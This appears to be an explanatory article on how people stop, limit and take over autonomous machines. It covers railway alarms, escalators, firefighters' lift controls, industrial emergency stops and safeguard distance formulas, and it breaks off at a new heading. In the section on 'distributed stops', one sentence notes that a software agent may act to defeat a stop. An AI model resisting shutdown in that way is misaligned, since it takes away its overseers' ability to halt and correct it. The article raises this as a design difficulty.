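# Human Control and Override of Autonomous Systems: How Machines Are Limited, Stopped and Taken Over, and Who Has the Authority

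## What an override is, and where a limit can sit

Human control of autonomous systems covers the ways people limit, stop, redirect or take over a machine that acts by itself, and the rules on who may do so. Broadly, an autonomous machine is any machine that operates without a person commanding each movement. Examples include lifts, escalators, warehouse robots, driverless taxis and software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

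Much of the subject predates the computer, and Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces it to the railways. An 1868 Act required British railway companies to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, and in 1893 the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains so that the engineer could control their speed.

A limit is a bound that someone sets in advance on what a machine may do, such as a top speed or a forbidden area. It works even when nobody is watching, but it cannot account for cases its designer did not foresee.

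An override is an action by a person or an outside body that displaces what the automatic system would otherwise do. Stopping, redirecting and taking over are all overrides. A stop ends or suspends the machine's action, as when a shopper presses the red button beside an escalator. Redirecting gives the machine a new instruction, which it carries out itself. For example, a dispatcher can send a driverless taxi round a closed street while the car's own software still steers. In a takeover, a person controls the machine directly, as when a firefighter turns a key inside a lift and works it floor by floor.

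The same handle can do more than one of these jobs. Perez notes that on current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

### Hardware, software or network

A limit or a stop has to sit somewhere, and the place decides much of how well it works.

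An interlock is a device that physically or electrically prevents an action unless a condition is met. On a workshop saw with a switch on its guard, opening the guard makes a relay (an electrically operated switch) cut the current to the motor. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on a working computer. Defeating the interlock usually requires someone to stand at the machine with a tool. The drawback is inflexibility, because the relay cuts the power whether a careless user or a trained mechanic opens the guard, and changing its behaviour means changing the wiring. Hardware also wears out, so brakes and the sensors that report a motor's position can fail.

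A speed cap in code can be much more selective. A robot's controller can allow fast arm movements in an empty workspace and slow ones when a person comes near, and an engineer can change both speeds without physically modifying the machine. But the cap depends on sensors detecting the person and a processor responding in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, emphasises timing. A good average response time is little assurance of safety, because a single correct command that arrives too late can still injure someone. The survey favours enforcing limits on speed, force and working area in controllers on the robot itself. The learned model that plans the task can propose movements, but the local controller refuses any that break the limits. The survey draws this advice from earlier literature and reports no new experiment, but its reasoning about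 delay is convincing.

Software can also be attacked remotely. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez recounts that it was discovered because it accidentally tripped those controllers, which shut the plant down. Without that mistake, the attackers could have left the plant running with its last automatic protection disabled.

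A limit or stop sent over a network originates furthest from the machine. A control centre can send one command to many vehicles, and its staff may know of a fire or a closed road that no single vehicle can detect. But the message takes time to travel, and often a person has to decide first. This makes the network too slow to handle balance, braking or a collision, where *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns the response to automatic protection on the machine. Network links can also fail. Anyone who can impersonate the control centre can command the same vehicles, so Perez wants every stop command to carry proof of who sent it and of that person's right to send it.

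Designers therefore tend to combine the three. A driverless vehicle might have brakes that work without the main computer, a speed cap in its software and a link to a control room. Combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail independently, and two that rely on the same sensor or power supply can fail together.

### Why "off" is not always safe

The safe state is the condition a machine should enter when it stops or fails, because it does the least harm there. For the saw, that is "off". Once the blade has stopped, it can't hurt anyone, and it will stay that way.

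An aircraft in flight is a counterexample. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, its order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The safe state was on the ground, and those aircraft could reach it only by continuing to fly, although the FAA had just judged the type unsafe.

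A chemical plant has a similar problem with heat and pressure. The running process keeps reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they must shut the plant down in a fixed order. Even when a court halts an operation as an imminent danger, American workplace safety law says that the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner" may stay. Machinery standards also distinguish between cutting power at once and slowing the machine under control before removing power.

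Switching off a car on a railway crossing leaves it in the path of a train, when driving a few more metres would have put it out of danger. A fixed rule such as "if in doubt, stop" cannot handle this case unless the car can also recognise where it is. For a robot, the safe response also depends on what it is doing. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, stopping at once may suit an arm bolted to the floor but be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or carrying something hot. It may be better to put the load down or back away slowly.

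Shutting a machine off can make it dangerous, because even a machine at rest may need power to stay there. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, which was safe for the burning engine but left the air brakes without a source of pressure. The air leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. Perez points out that the regulators' response concerned how to secure a train after it has stopped.

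### Conflicting commands, lost links and resets

When several people and programs can command one machine, their commands will sometimes conflict. A priority order is the fixed ranking that determines which command the machine follows. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop and that the stop override all other functions. Robot designers also have to rank programs against each other, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives force and collision protection priority over the model that plans the task.

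A stop control that overrides every other command does so even when someone misuses it. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. This is one argument for letting the driver overrule a passenger's alarm between stations, although a frightened passenger must then wait for the driver to decide whether to stop.

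Loss-of-link behaviour is what a remotely supervised machine does when it loses its connection. The designer has to choose it beforehand, because nobody can send a correction then. Railways dealt with an early version of this problem by using detonators, small explosive charges that staff clipped to the rail to warn an approaching driver. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed with caution. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Many process plants apply the same principle electrically, so that a lost signal or a power failure drives the equipment towards its safe state.

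A machine that stops every time a message is lost may halt often and in bad places. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes instead that the robot give up the tasks that depended on the connection and keep the functions it needs to balance, brake and support its load.

A reset is the deliberate step that allows a stopped machine to run again. It matters because the danger may remain after the stop command ends. For example, someone may release an escalator's stop button while a rider's sleeve is still caught in the steps. Inspectors therefore check that releasing the button does not restart the escalator and that any automatic starting device stays inactive.

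### Four questions and four types of stop

Devices and definitions leave open who should use them and when. Perez, who also had two language models code some 1,400 reported AI incidents for what had stopped them, argues that a stop is an institution as much as a piece of equipment. He puts four questions to it:

- What is it technically possible to stop, how fast, and with what harm from the stop itself?
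- Who may stop it, and under what conditions?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is good enough?

Oil refineries show why the last two questions differ. A worker beside a leaking pipe may have the best evidence of a hazard but no power to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown "based on a process safety hazard". The power to order one belongs to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who is trained to carry it out.

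People can also misinterpret the evidence they receive. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, before a release of toxic gas killed four workers. The operators attributed the alarms to a familiar drainage fault.

Perez derives four types of stop from his case studies. In a simple stop, such as an escalator's, the danger is in plain view, anyone may press the button, and pressing it generally makes people safer. A process plant needs a sequenced stop, in which trained operators must carry out the steps in the right order.

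His example of a networked stop is the railway, where halting one train changes what the trains behind it may safely do. Stopping a train therefore involves alerting other people as well as applying the brakes. A train crew can do this by clipping a short wire across both rails. The signalling system then registers that stretch of track as occupied and automatically turns the signals protecting it to danger. Passengers have no such direct method. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had been received.

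Perez's fourth type, the distributed stop, applies to software agents. Such an agent may use a model run by one company, a program on another company's servers and tools belonging to several more. If one part is halted, the others can keep working, and halting doesn't reverse payments already made. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, an agent may also act to defeat the stop.

The types are more useful as a list of difficulties than as categories for sorting machines, and Perez accepts that real cases can mix them. A driverless taxi with a passenger in distress may only need to stop, but if it is on a railway crossing it must first move clear, so the order of actions matters. Stopping a whole fleet also affects the traffic around every car.

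Restarting a machine should be a separate question, because the person entitled to stop it is often the wrong person to restart it. Perez discusses restarting at length but leaves it out of his four questions. Any rider may stop an escalator, but under the Pennsylvania Code the public stop button must not be able to start one, and any starting switch within the public's reach must need a key or sit in a locked box. Under TSASK's *Escalator Moving Walk Startup Checklist* (2024) in Saskatchewan, a trained, authorised person initials each start-up after checking, among other things, that the approach is clear and the stop switches work. With automatic starting, the worry is that nobody is watching. The California Department of Industrial Relations allows it only with prior approval, and the escalator must have a means of preventing a start while someone is on the steps.

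Aviation keeps the same separation on a larger scale. The FAA lifted its order on the 737 MAX in November 2020, some twenty months after the grounding, and each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. No date in the original order would have returned the fleet to service by itself. By contrast, Perez found no AI law or policy among the forty he surveyed that settles who may authorise a return to service. The escalator has an answer to all five questions:

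| Question | The escalator stop button |
|---|---|
| What is it technically possible to stop? | The whole machine, at once. The button cuts the power and applies the brake, though the sudden halt can make riders fall. |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present. London's railway byelaws provide for a fine if there was no emergency. |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible danger, such as a fallen rider or trapped clothing. |
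| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's. Nobody needs training to recognise the danger. |
| Who may restart it? | Someone with the key or access to the locked switch in Pennsylvania; a trained, authorised person in Saskatchewan. |

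## How firefighters take control of lifts

Any bystander can stop an escalator by pressing its stop button, but in a burning building passengers lose control of the lifts. Their buttons stop working, the cars travel to a floor where people can get out, and a firefighter with a key then controls them.

In the United States, the rules for firefighters' control of lifts come from A17.1, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) safety code for lifts and escalators. The code defines two modes. Lift recall, or Phase I, sends lifts to a set floor and takes them out of public use. In-car operation, or Phase II, lets a firefighter inside the lift control it with a key.

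According to *ASME A17.1-2025*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute, the latest edition of the code dates from 2025, but with some exceptions the code applies only to new installations. Firefighters therefore meet lifts built to many different editions, sometimes in the same street. The details of both phases below come from the 2007 edition unless another date is given.

### Why lifts were dangerous in fires

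During a fire, a lift's buttons can send it to the burning floor. A passenger may choose that floor without knowing about the fire, or people waiting there may call the lift. Heat can also trigger a call by melting or deforming a call button or its wiring, as Sumka describes in *Presently, Elevators Are Not Safe in Fire Emergencies*.

Bukowski explains in *Status of the Use of Elevators in Fires* that light beams across the doorway prevented lift doors from closing on passengers. Smoke could block the beams, and the doors then stayed open and the car could not leave the floor.

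Bukowski, a fire engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the firefighters' controls to a few such incidents in the 1970s. Sumka, an engineer at Westinghouse Elevator, dates the first rules slightly earlier, to an appendix that ASME added to the code in 1969. A committee formed in 1971 then wrote rules for the body of the code, and these appeared in a 1973 supplement.

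Under the 1973 rule, as described in ASME's *Guide for Emergency Personnel* (2015), lifts that served three or more landings, or travelled at least 25 feet (7.6 metres), needed a key switch in the main lobby and smoke detectors in the lift lobbies. Only lifts that travelled 70 feet (21 metres) or more needed a switch inside the car. A shorter lift from that period could therefore comply with the code without giving firefighters a way to drive it.

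### Phase I: recalling the cars

Under ASME (2007), a firefighter can start a recall by turning a key switch marked "FIRE RECALL" in the lobby. There may be a second switch at the building's fire control station. A fire detector can also start the recall, but only if it is in a lift lobby, in the lift's machine room or control room, or in the shaft. Other alarms must not start it. Sumka gives the example of a wastebasket smouldering some distance from the lifts, which would not justify taking them out of service. Lifts can therefore run normally with a fire in the building until smoke reaches one of those detectors or somebody turns the key.

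Once the recall starts, the controls cancel all calls and disable the call buttons in the cars and on the landings. What each car does depends on where it is:

- A car already travelling towards the recall floor continues there without stopping.
- A car travelling away from it reverses at or before the next available landing, without opening its doors.
- A car standing open at another floor closes its doors and leaves at once.

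A lit symbol and a sound inside the car alert passengers to the change. At the recall floor, the doors open and stay open. Sumka explains that this lets the first firefighters to arrive see at a glance which cars are down and empty, whereas closed doors would force them to search for people trapped inside.

The recall floor is normally the "designated level", usually the lobby or ground floor. Since 1981 the code has also provided for an alternate level, which the cars use if the detector that starts the recall is on the designated level or in a machine room on that level.

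The first detector to operate determines where the cars go, and later alarms may not change that destination. ASME's guide explains that smoke spreads through a building, so later alarms are poor evidence of where the fire started. Firefighters can override the destination. In a building with two recall switches, they check that the lobby is safe and then turn both switches to "ON", which brings the cars down.

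To end Phase I, someone has to turn the lobby key to "RESET" and then to "OFF". This works only if no detector is still in alarm and any second switch is off. A power cut does not cancel Phase I. Older lobby switches had a "BYPASS" position that returned the lifts to normal service regardless of the smoke detectors. ASME replaced it in 2000, reasoning that staff could isolate a faulty detector at the fire alarm panel, whereas the bypass disabled every recall detector at once.

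A few uses of the lift take priority over recall. A mechanic who has put a lift into inspection mode keeps control of it during both phases, because the mechanic may be standing on top of the car. A continuous alarm alerts the mechanic to the emergency. A lift in hospital service also stays under its operator's control. If a lift with an ordinary attendant is parked away from the recall floor, its recall is delayed by 10 to 30 seconds.

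### Phase II: driving the car from inside

The key switch in the car has no effect until Phase I has brought the car to the recall floor. The firefighter then unlocks a small panel, turns the switch marked "FIRE OPERATION" to "ON" and presses a floor button. From that point the car responds only to the person inside it.

The firefighter works the doors by holding down a button. To leave a floor, the firefighter holds "CLOSE" until the doors have shut completely. Sliding doors reopen if the firefighter releases the button too soon. On arrival, the doors stay shut until the firefighter holds "OPEN", and they close again if the firefighter lets go before they are fully open.

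This lets firefighters check the landing cautiously. Under ASME's guide, they look around the doors for smoke or water, press the button briefly to open a gap, and open the doors fully only if conditions outside are safe. Someone who recoils from heat releases the button, and the doors close without another decision.

Two other switch positions control what the car does when the firefighter gets out. "HOLD" keeps it at the floor with the doors open, and the firefighter can remove the key without people who are trying to leave taking the lift. "OFF" closes the doors and sends the car back to the recall floor for another crew. Phase II ends only when the car is at the recall floor with the switch at "OFF" and the doors open.

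The panel also has two ways to interrupt a journey. "CALL CANCEL" stops the car at or before the next available landing, and the "STOP" switch halts it immediately, possibly between floors. According to Fire Engineering's *Operating Elevator Cars During a Building Fire*, ASME took the stop switch out of public reach in 1987, and firefighters later asked for one. The lift industry objected that criminals could misuse a switch within the public's reach. To address this, the 2004 edition put the switch behind the locked cover.

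### Which safety devices can still delay the car

Many of a lift's everyday safety devices work by keeping the car where it is. During a fire, that may be the worst place for it, so the code requires some of these devices to be disabled.

| Device | During Phase I | During Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Door sensor that smoke or flame can affect, such as a light beam | Off at once | Off |
| Mechanical door edge that reopens the door on contact | May stay on | Off |
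| "Door open" button in the car | Off once the car leaves a landing, until it reaches the recall floor | On, under constant pressure |
| Stop switch in the car | Off once the car moves | On, behind the locked cover |
| Load sensor | Cannot hold a car at or below its rated load | Cannot hold a car at or below its rated load |

Recall disables the doors' light beam because smoke can interrupt it just as a passenger would. A mechanical edge responds only to contact, so smoke cannot trigger it and it may keep working during recall. In Phase II, automatic protection is easier to do without because a trained person is watching the doorway and can reverse the doors by releasing a button. The code gives no reason for disabling the passengers' stop switch, but a frightened passenger who pressed it could strand everyone between floors.

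The national code prevents a load sensor from holding a car that is within its capacity, but an overfilled car may still fail to start. New York City's *Emergency operation and signaling devices*, a rule that amends the 2013 edition of the code, bars any load-measuring device from preventing Phase I or Phase II, whatever the weight. People who crowd into a lift on a smoky floor can then leave without anyone having to get out first, but the machinery may have to move more than its rated load. *Elevators 101*, Leihbacher's guide for fire crews, warns that overloading can stall a lift, especially an old one, and that one firefighter with tools and breathing apparatus can weigh nearly 300 pounds (136 kilograms).

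The interlocks that stop a lift from moving with its doors open remain in force when firefighters take control. ASME's 1973 rule did let firefighters bypass them while the car travelled down, by holding the in-car switch in a particular position. The next supplement deleted that position, and the 2015 guide advises owners to deactivate any that remain because they are dangerous to use.

### A fire on the ninth floor

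Suppose a twenty-storey office building has a group of four lifts with both phases. The ground floor is the designated level, the second floor is the alternate, and the machine room is on the roof. A fire starts in an office on the ninth floor. The lifts keep running normally at first, because the smoke has not reached the lobby detector.

When emergency recall begins, one car is rising past the fifth floor with a passenger for the fifteenth. It stops at the next available landing, keeps its doors shut, and goes down to the ground floor. Another car, descending from the fourteenth floor, passes the ninth without stopping, although someone there has pressed the call button. A third stands open on the ninth floor with smoke in the doorway. Recall disables the light beam that would otherwise hold its doors open, so they close and the car leaves. The fourth is already on the ground floor and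 opens its doors. Anyone who reaches the ninth-floor lobby a minute later will find that the call buttons don't work and must take the stairs.

The firefighters check the alarm panel for the lowest floor in alarm, turn the lobby key to "ON" and enter one of the waiting cars. With the fire on the ninth floor, they get out on the seventh. Leihbacher recommends getting out at least two floors below the fire because floor counts can be wrong. Some buildings skip the thirteenth floor, and others do not count the lobby. On the way up, the crew stops at intervals to shine a torch up the shaft, look for smoke and check that the car still responds to its controls. One firefighter stays in the car to fetch the next crew.

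Now suppose the fire starts in a ground-floor shop and the lobby detector operates first. All four cars go to the second floor and open their doors. Firefighters who enter the lobby find no lifts waiting. They must walk up one floor or, if the lobby is safe, use the recall switches to bring the cars down. If smoke later sets off the detector on the ninth floor, the cars stay on the second.

Only the first alarm determines where the cars go. If the ninth-floor detector operates first, they go to the ground-floor lobby and stay there with their doors open, even if smoke then reaches that lobby. The code assumes that the first detector to operate is nearest the fire, which is usually sensible. But Sumka also describes how smoke can enter a lift shaft on the lower floors and leave it near the top. If smoke from a ground-floor fire reached an upper lobby's detector before the one downstairs, the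 recall would take people to the burning floor.

### Two standards in Europe

In Europe the two phases belong to separate standards and, largely, to separate lifts. EN 81-73 deals with recall. According to the Estonian standards body's summary of its scope (EVS, 2020), it covers how new passenger lifts behave when they receive a recall signal during a fire, but excludes lifts that stay in use during the fire and lifts for evacuating a building. The contents list of CEN's *SIST EN 81-73:2020* (2020) includes designated landings, a manual recall device and a prohibition sign, so recall under this standard resembles Phase I.

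Lifts that stay in use during a fire come under EN 81-72, the European standard for firefighters' lifts, which began as a British standard and changed little when Europe adopted it. Bukowski recounts that in the mid-1980s Britain began to require a firefighters' lift, inside a protected firefighting shaft, in new buildings taller than 30 metres.

The American approach gives firefighters a key switch in nearly every new lift, including many without special protection against smoke or water. The European approach allows the takeover only in lifts designed to keep working during a fire, so a crew may have fewer lifts to choose from but more reason to trust the one it uses. That lift's safety still depends heavily on the building. EVS (2015) lists hazards that the 2015 edition of EN 81-72 leaves to the building's designer, including too few firefighters' lifts, a fire in the lift's own shaft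 and drainage that does not work.

The International Building Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt, has required a "fire service access" lift since 2009 in buildings with an occupied floor more than 120 feet (37 metres) above fire-engine access. The 2012 edition generally requires two. Such a lift needs a smoke-resistant lobby beside a staircase, standby power, wiring that can withstand fire for two hours and a way to keep sprinkler water out of the shaft, according to *Elevators for Fire Service Access and Occupant Evacuation* (2014). Any fire alarm in the building starts Phase I on these lifts, so a car is waiting when the crew arrives.

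### When the override fails

A New York City Fire Department study found that firefighters' lift controls failed or malfunctioned at one-third of the city's major high-rise fires in the 1990s. Leihbacher cites the figure from a 1999 book by Vincent Dunn, a retired deputy chief. It covers only major fires in one city, and "malfunctioned" could mean anything from a minor fault to a car that never came. Still, this is a poor record for equipment needed mainly in emergencies. Leihbacher blames bad maintenance, wrong wiring in older installations, mistakes during repairs, vandalism, and heat, smoke or water in the shaft.

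Water from firefighting is a particular problem. Sumka warns that it can short-circuit the safety wiring and let a lift run with its doors open, or wet the brake so that the car slips up or down depending on its load. Under the 2007 code, wet electrical equipment on the landing side of the shaft must not disable Phase II once it is running, but this requirement does not cover water inside the machine room. A flashing symbol in the car warns of smoke or heat in the machine room or shaft, and ASME's guide tells firefighters to get out at the first safe opportunity if it appears.

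Fire crews can also stop their own lift, because many commanders, Leihbacher notes, routinely order a building's main power shut down. Standby power may not help. In the 1980 fire at the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas, which killed 84 people, the electrical distribution panel exploded. If a lift has only a weak battery left, the code requires it to go to the closest landing it can reach and open its doors. The doors begin to close again within 15 seconds, but anyone inside can still use the "door open" button.

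Firefighters can also lose access to a lift that is working as designed. In a scenario Leihbacher describes, the first crew rides to the twentieth floor and leaves the car on "HOLD". The fire worsens, and the crew calls for help. A second crew turns the recall key in the lobby, but it has no effect because the lobby switch cannot overrule a car in Phase II. The feature that stops fleeing occupants from taking the car also prevents the second crew from using it. Leihbacher prefers to leave a trained firefighter with a radio in the car, but a small crew may find it hard to spare one.

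Buildings from before the 1970s may have no firefighters' controls. Leihbacher advises against ever using a lift without Phase II at a serious high-rise fire, and many departments tell crews to take the stairs to any fire on the sixth floor or below. According to Fire Engineering, a trade magazine, the crews that become trapped in the car or on the burning floor are usually the first to arrive, sometimes because equipment fails and sometimes because people skip the procedure. The magazine says departments often keep such accidents to themselves, although lessons from the Regis Tower fire in Memphis in April 1994 did reach other fire services.

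#### The key

Firefighters need the right key to use these controls. The code requires the building to keep keys on the premises, where firefighters can reach them but the public cannot. If the key is missing, a detector can still recall the cars, but nobody can start Phase II. Some older lobby switches cause the same problem because they trap the key during recall, when the crew needs it inside the car.

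Before 2007, different lifts could need different keys, and firefighters complained. The 2007 edition of the code introduced a common key, the FEO-K1, for new lifts. The code limits possession of the key to lift and emergency personnel, manufacturers and people authorised to test the system. A common key saves time at a fire, but a stolen or copied one fits every lift that uses the design. The code prints the pattern of the cuts, so the shape is not secret and security depends on controlling who has a key.

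A city can choose a different key. The City of Phoenix's *Building Construction Code Change Proposal* (2025), in force since August 2025, replaces the national FEO-K1 key with the "AZFS" key, which the city's fire crews already used. Crews can therefore use the same key in old and new lifts in Phoenix, but a crew that carries only the national key could not operate them.

### Letting occupants leave by lift

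For decades signs in American lift lobbies have told people to take the stairs in a fire. In a very tall building that advice is hard to follow, and some people cannot use stairs at all. According to Bukowski, lifts sized for the morning and evening rush can in principle empty an office building in 30 minutes to an hour.

In February 1974, a fire at the Joelma Building in São Paulo killed 179 of the 601 people inside. Sumka reports that about 300 of the 422 survivors escaped by lift. He attributes this to the operators, who ran the cars directly to the floors where people needed them, and to luck, since the power did not fail early on. Smoke and heat eventually disabled the lifts.

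At a workshop in March 2004, firefighters and lift makers agreed that existing technology could make lifts safe for occupants during a fire. They reasoned that the lobby and shaft detectors used in Phase I recall had proved effective at taking lifts out of service before conditions became unsafe, so people could use the lifts to leave until the recall.

*Use of Elevators During Emergencies* (2014), by the chair of the two ASME groups that followed up the workshop, describes the resulting addition to the 2013 edition of A17.1, an optional mode called Occupant Evacuation Operation. This mode starts when a fire alarm sounds somewhere that does not trigger recall, such as an office away from the lifts. The cars then collect people from the fire floor and the two floors on either side of it, and take them only to the exit level.

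In the twenty-storey building, a detector in the ninth-floor office would start an evacuation of floors seven to eleven. A second alarm on the fourteenth floor would extend the zone to the sixteenth. If smoke reached the ninth-floor lift lobby, evacuation would end and Phase I would begin.

In contrast to New York's rule for recall, a car above its rated load stays at the floor with its doors open while a recorded voice tells people that it is overloaded. Firefighters can recall one car at a time for their own use and leave the others for the evacuation.

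A building needs extra safety features before occupants can use its lifts to escape a fire. ASME's group wanted lobbies that could shelter a quarter of each floor's occupants, with direct access to a staircase, and air pressure to keep smoke out of the lobbies and shafts. Displays would tell people whether a lift was coming and how long the wait would be. Without them, people trained never to use a lift in a fire might refuse one, while others might wait for a lift that had gone out of service.

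The two ASME groups met 29 times each over eight years, but they based their case on analysing hazards in advance. No building was using the new mode when the chair reported in 2014, so the groups could not yet show how frightened people would behave with it.

### Who holds which power

ASME's committee writes the model text, including the list of detectors that may start a recall. The text becomes binding when a state or city adopts it, and that authority can change it or leave parts out. Sumka put the number of separate codes in the United States at about 14,000, most of which followed A17.1 with some deviations. New York's load rule and Phoenix's key are two such deviations. Colley Elevator (2026), a lift contractor's blog, reports that a state board declined to adopt the code's provisions for operating lifts remotely, partly because nobody could verify what a company was controlling.

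Before a fire, the building's owner is responsible for maintaining the detectors, keeping the key where a crew can find it and, in an older building, deciding whether to install newer controls that the law may not require. During a fire, firefighters don't need the owner's consent to take over the lifts. A smoke detector can start the recall with nobody present, and its position determines where the cars go, but it cannot override a firefighter operating a car in Phase II.

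The firefighter may override the floor set by the detector and drive the car towards a fire that everyone else must leave. The code lets the firefighter decide when to open the doors, and it provides no switch that building staff or a colleague in the lobby could use to take back control of the car. Returning the lifts to public use also requires a key, and even a firefighter cannot do it with the lobby switch while a detector is still in alarm.

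## Emergency stops and interlocks built in hardware

A firefighter's key works only while the lift's controller is working. The red emergency stop button on a factory machine has the simpler job of stopping the machine even when the controller has failed.

### From the button to the motor

An industrial emergency stop is usually a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Behind the button, a small current flows through closed contacts to a safety relay. While the relay receives this current, it keeps the contactors closed, which are the heavy switches that feed the motor. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and cuts the current to the relay. Springs then open the contactors, and the motor loses power. Many machines also have a spring-applied brake that an electromagnet holds off, so the brake engages when the power is cut.

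As in many process plants, losing the signal stops the machine, so a cut wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply has the same effect as pressing the button. A short circuit can prevent the button from working, because current can bypass the open contacts. Designers therefore run two channels through the button and compare them. According to Omron's *Techman Robot Safety Manual*, a discrepancy in the emergency-stop signals triggers a controlled stop of the robot arm, while other faults in the circuit cut its power immediately.

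An emergency stop button latches when pressed. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, no start command may take effect until a person deliberately releases the button. As on an escalator, releasing it must not restart the machine. The previous edition (ISO, 2006) made mechanical latching and manual reset compulsory. Because the reset takes place at the button, someone has to return to where a colleague saw the danger.

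ISO 13850 also requires a design that lets people press the emergency stop without first weighing the consequences, although people still hesitate. The designer must therefore work out those consequences beforehand. Some machine tools, for example, hold a steel part with an electromagnet. If the emergency stop cut power to the magnet as well as the motor, the part could fly off, so the magnet has to stay on. The stop also must not prevent the release of a trapped person.

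By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. ISO allows a button to control a smaller zone where stopping a whole production line would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which zone each button controls.

Even an emergency stop that works perfectly is only a back-up, because someone has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and by then a hand may already be caught in a machine's rollers. ISO 13850 therefore forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and interlocks, which don't depend on anyone deciding to act.

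### Three ways to stop

Cutting the power is not always the quickest way to stop a heavy machine. A motor without power cannot brake, so a large saw blade may spin on for many seconds. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), an edition of the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard distinguishes three stop categories, which Schneider Electric, a maker of motor drives, sets out by what happens to the power:

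| Category | Power to the motors | Where it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Machines that stop quickly by themselves, or whose drive may be faulty | The machine may coast or leave its path |
| 1 | Kept on for braking, then cut | Printing presses, rolling mills, warehouse vehicles | Braking needs a working drive |
| 2 | Kept on after the stop | Robots that pause while a worker is near | A fault could set the machine moving again |

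A cold-rolling mill, which squeezes metal sheet between rollers under high tension, needs a category 1 (controlled) stop. According to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, cutting the power immediately would leave the sheet taut and liable to break. A controlled stop lowers the tension before cutting the power.

Category 1 has a weakness, because the electronics that caused the emergency may also have to do the braking. Universal Robots' *Glossary* therefore assigns category 0 to cases where the arm exceeds a safety limit or its safety controls develop a fault. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swing off its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* does not count the controlled braking in category 1 as safety-relevant, so the protection comes from the power cut that follows.

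Control Design, a trade magazine, treats emergency stops as category 1 and reserves category 0 for cases such as a fire. ISO allows either category, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 cannot serve as an emergency stop because it leaves the motors powered.

It does suit a collaborative robot, which shares its workspace with people and may have to pause whenever a worker steps in. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, explains that keeping the power on speeds up the restart and reduces wear on the contactors. Sensors monitor the area, and any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume by itself once the sensors confirm that everyone has left. It may never do so after an emergency stop, because the person who pressed the button may have seen something that the sensors cannot detect.

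### How far away a safeguard must stand

A light curtain is a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. It protects people only if the machine stops before they reach the moving parts. ISO 13855 supplies the rule for where to put it, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance between the safeguard and the hazard.
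- K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a moving hand or arm.
- T is the total time from detecting the person to making the machine safe.
- DDS is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before it reacts.
- Z is a supplement for matters such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

Suppose a person walks towards a machine that takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the allowance for reaching past the beams is 0.85 metres, and Z is zero. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres while the machine stops. Adding 0.85 gives 1.49 metres.

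If the brakes wear and the stop takes 0.6 seconds, the required distance grows to 1.81 metres, and a curtain that was in the right place is now too close. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, notes that an engineer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements.

Older manuals give the formula as S = (K × T) + C, where S is the "minimum distance". The current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), renames S, and C is now DDS, according to the trade magazine *Controls, Drives & Automation*.

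The formula also shows when a light curtain or a simple door switch is the wrong device. If a saw blade coasts for ten seconds, a walking person covers 16 metres before it stops, and few workshops have room to put the safeguard that far away. The better choice is an interlock that keeps the guard locked until the blade has stopped.

For a machine that moves in an unpredictable direction relative to people, the 2024 edition adds the distance the machine travels while stopping. If a warehouse robot is moving at 1 metre per second, and its controls take 0.1 seconds to respond before it brakes steadily for 0.5 seconds, it travels 0.35 metres before stopping. A walking person covers 0.96 metres in the same 0.6 seconds. With the 0.85-metre allowance added, the robot needs to detect the person at least 2.16 metres away.

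These distances assume that people are aged 14 or over and are walking or reaching. ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling. If a person can stand entirely inside the guarded area, the standard also requires the designer to prevent a restart while someone is there, for instance by placing the reset button where nobody inside can reach it.

### Rating the reliability of a safety function

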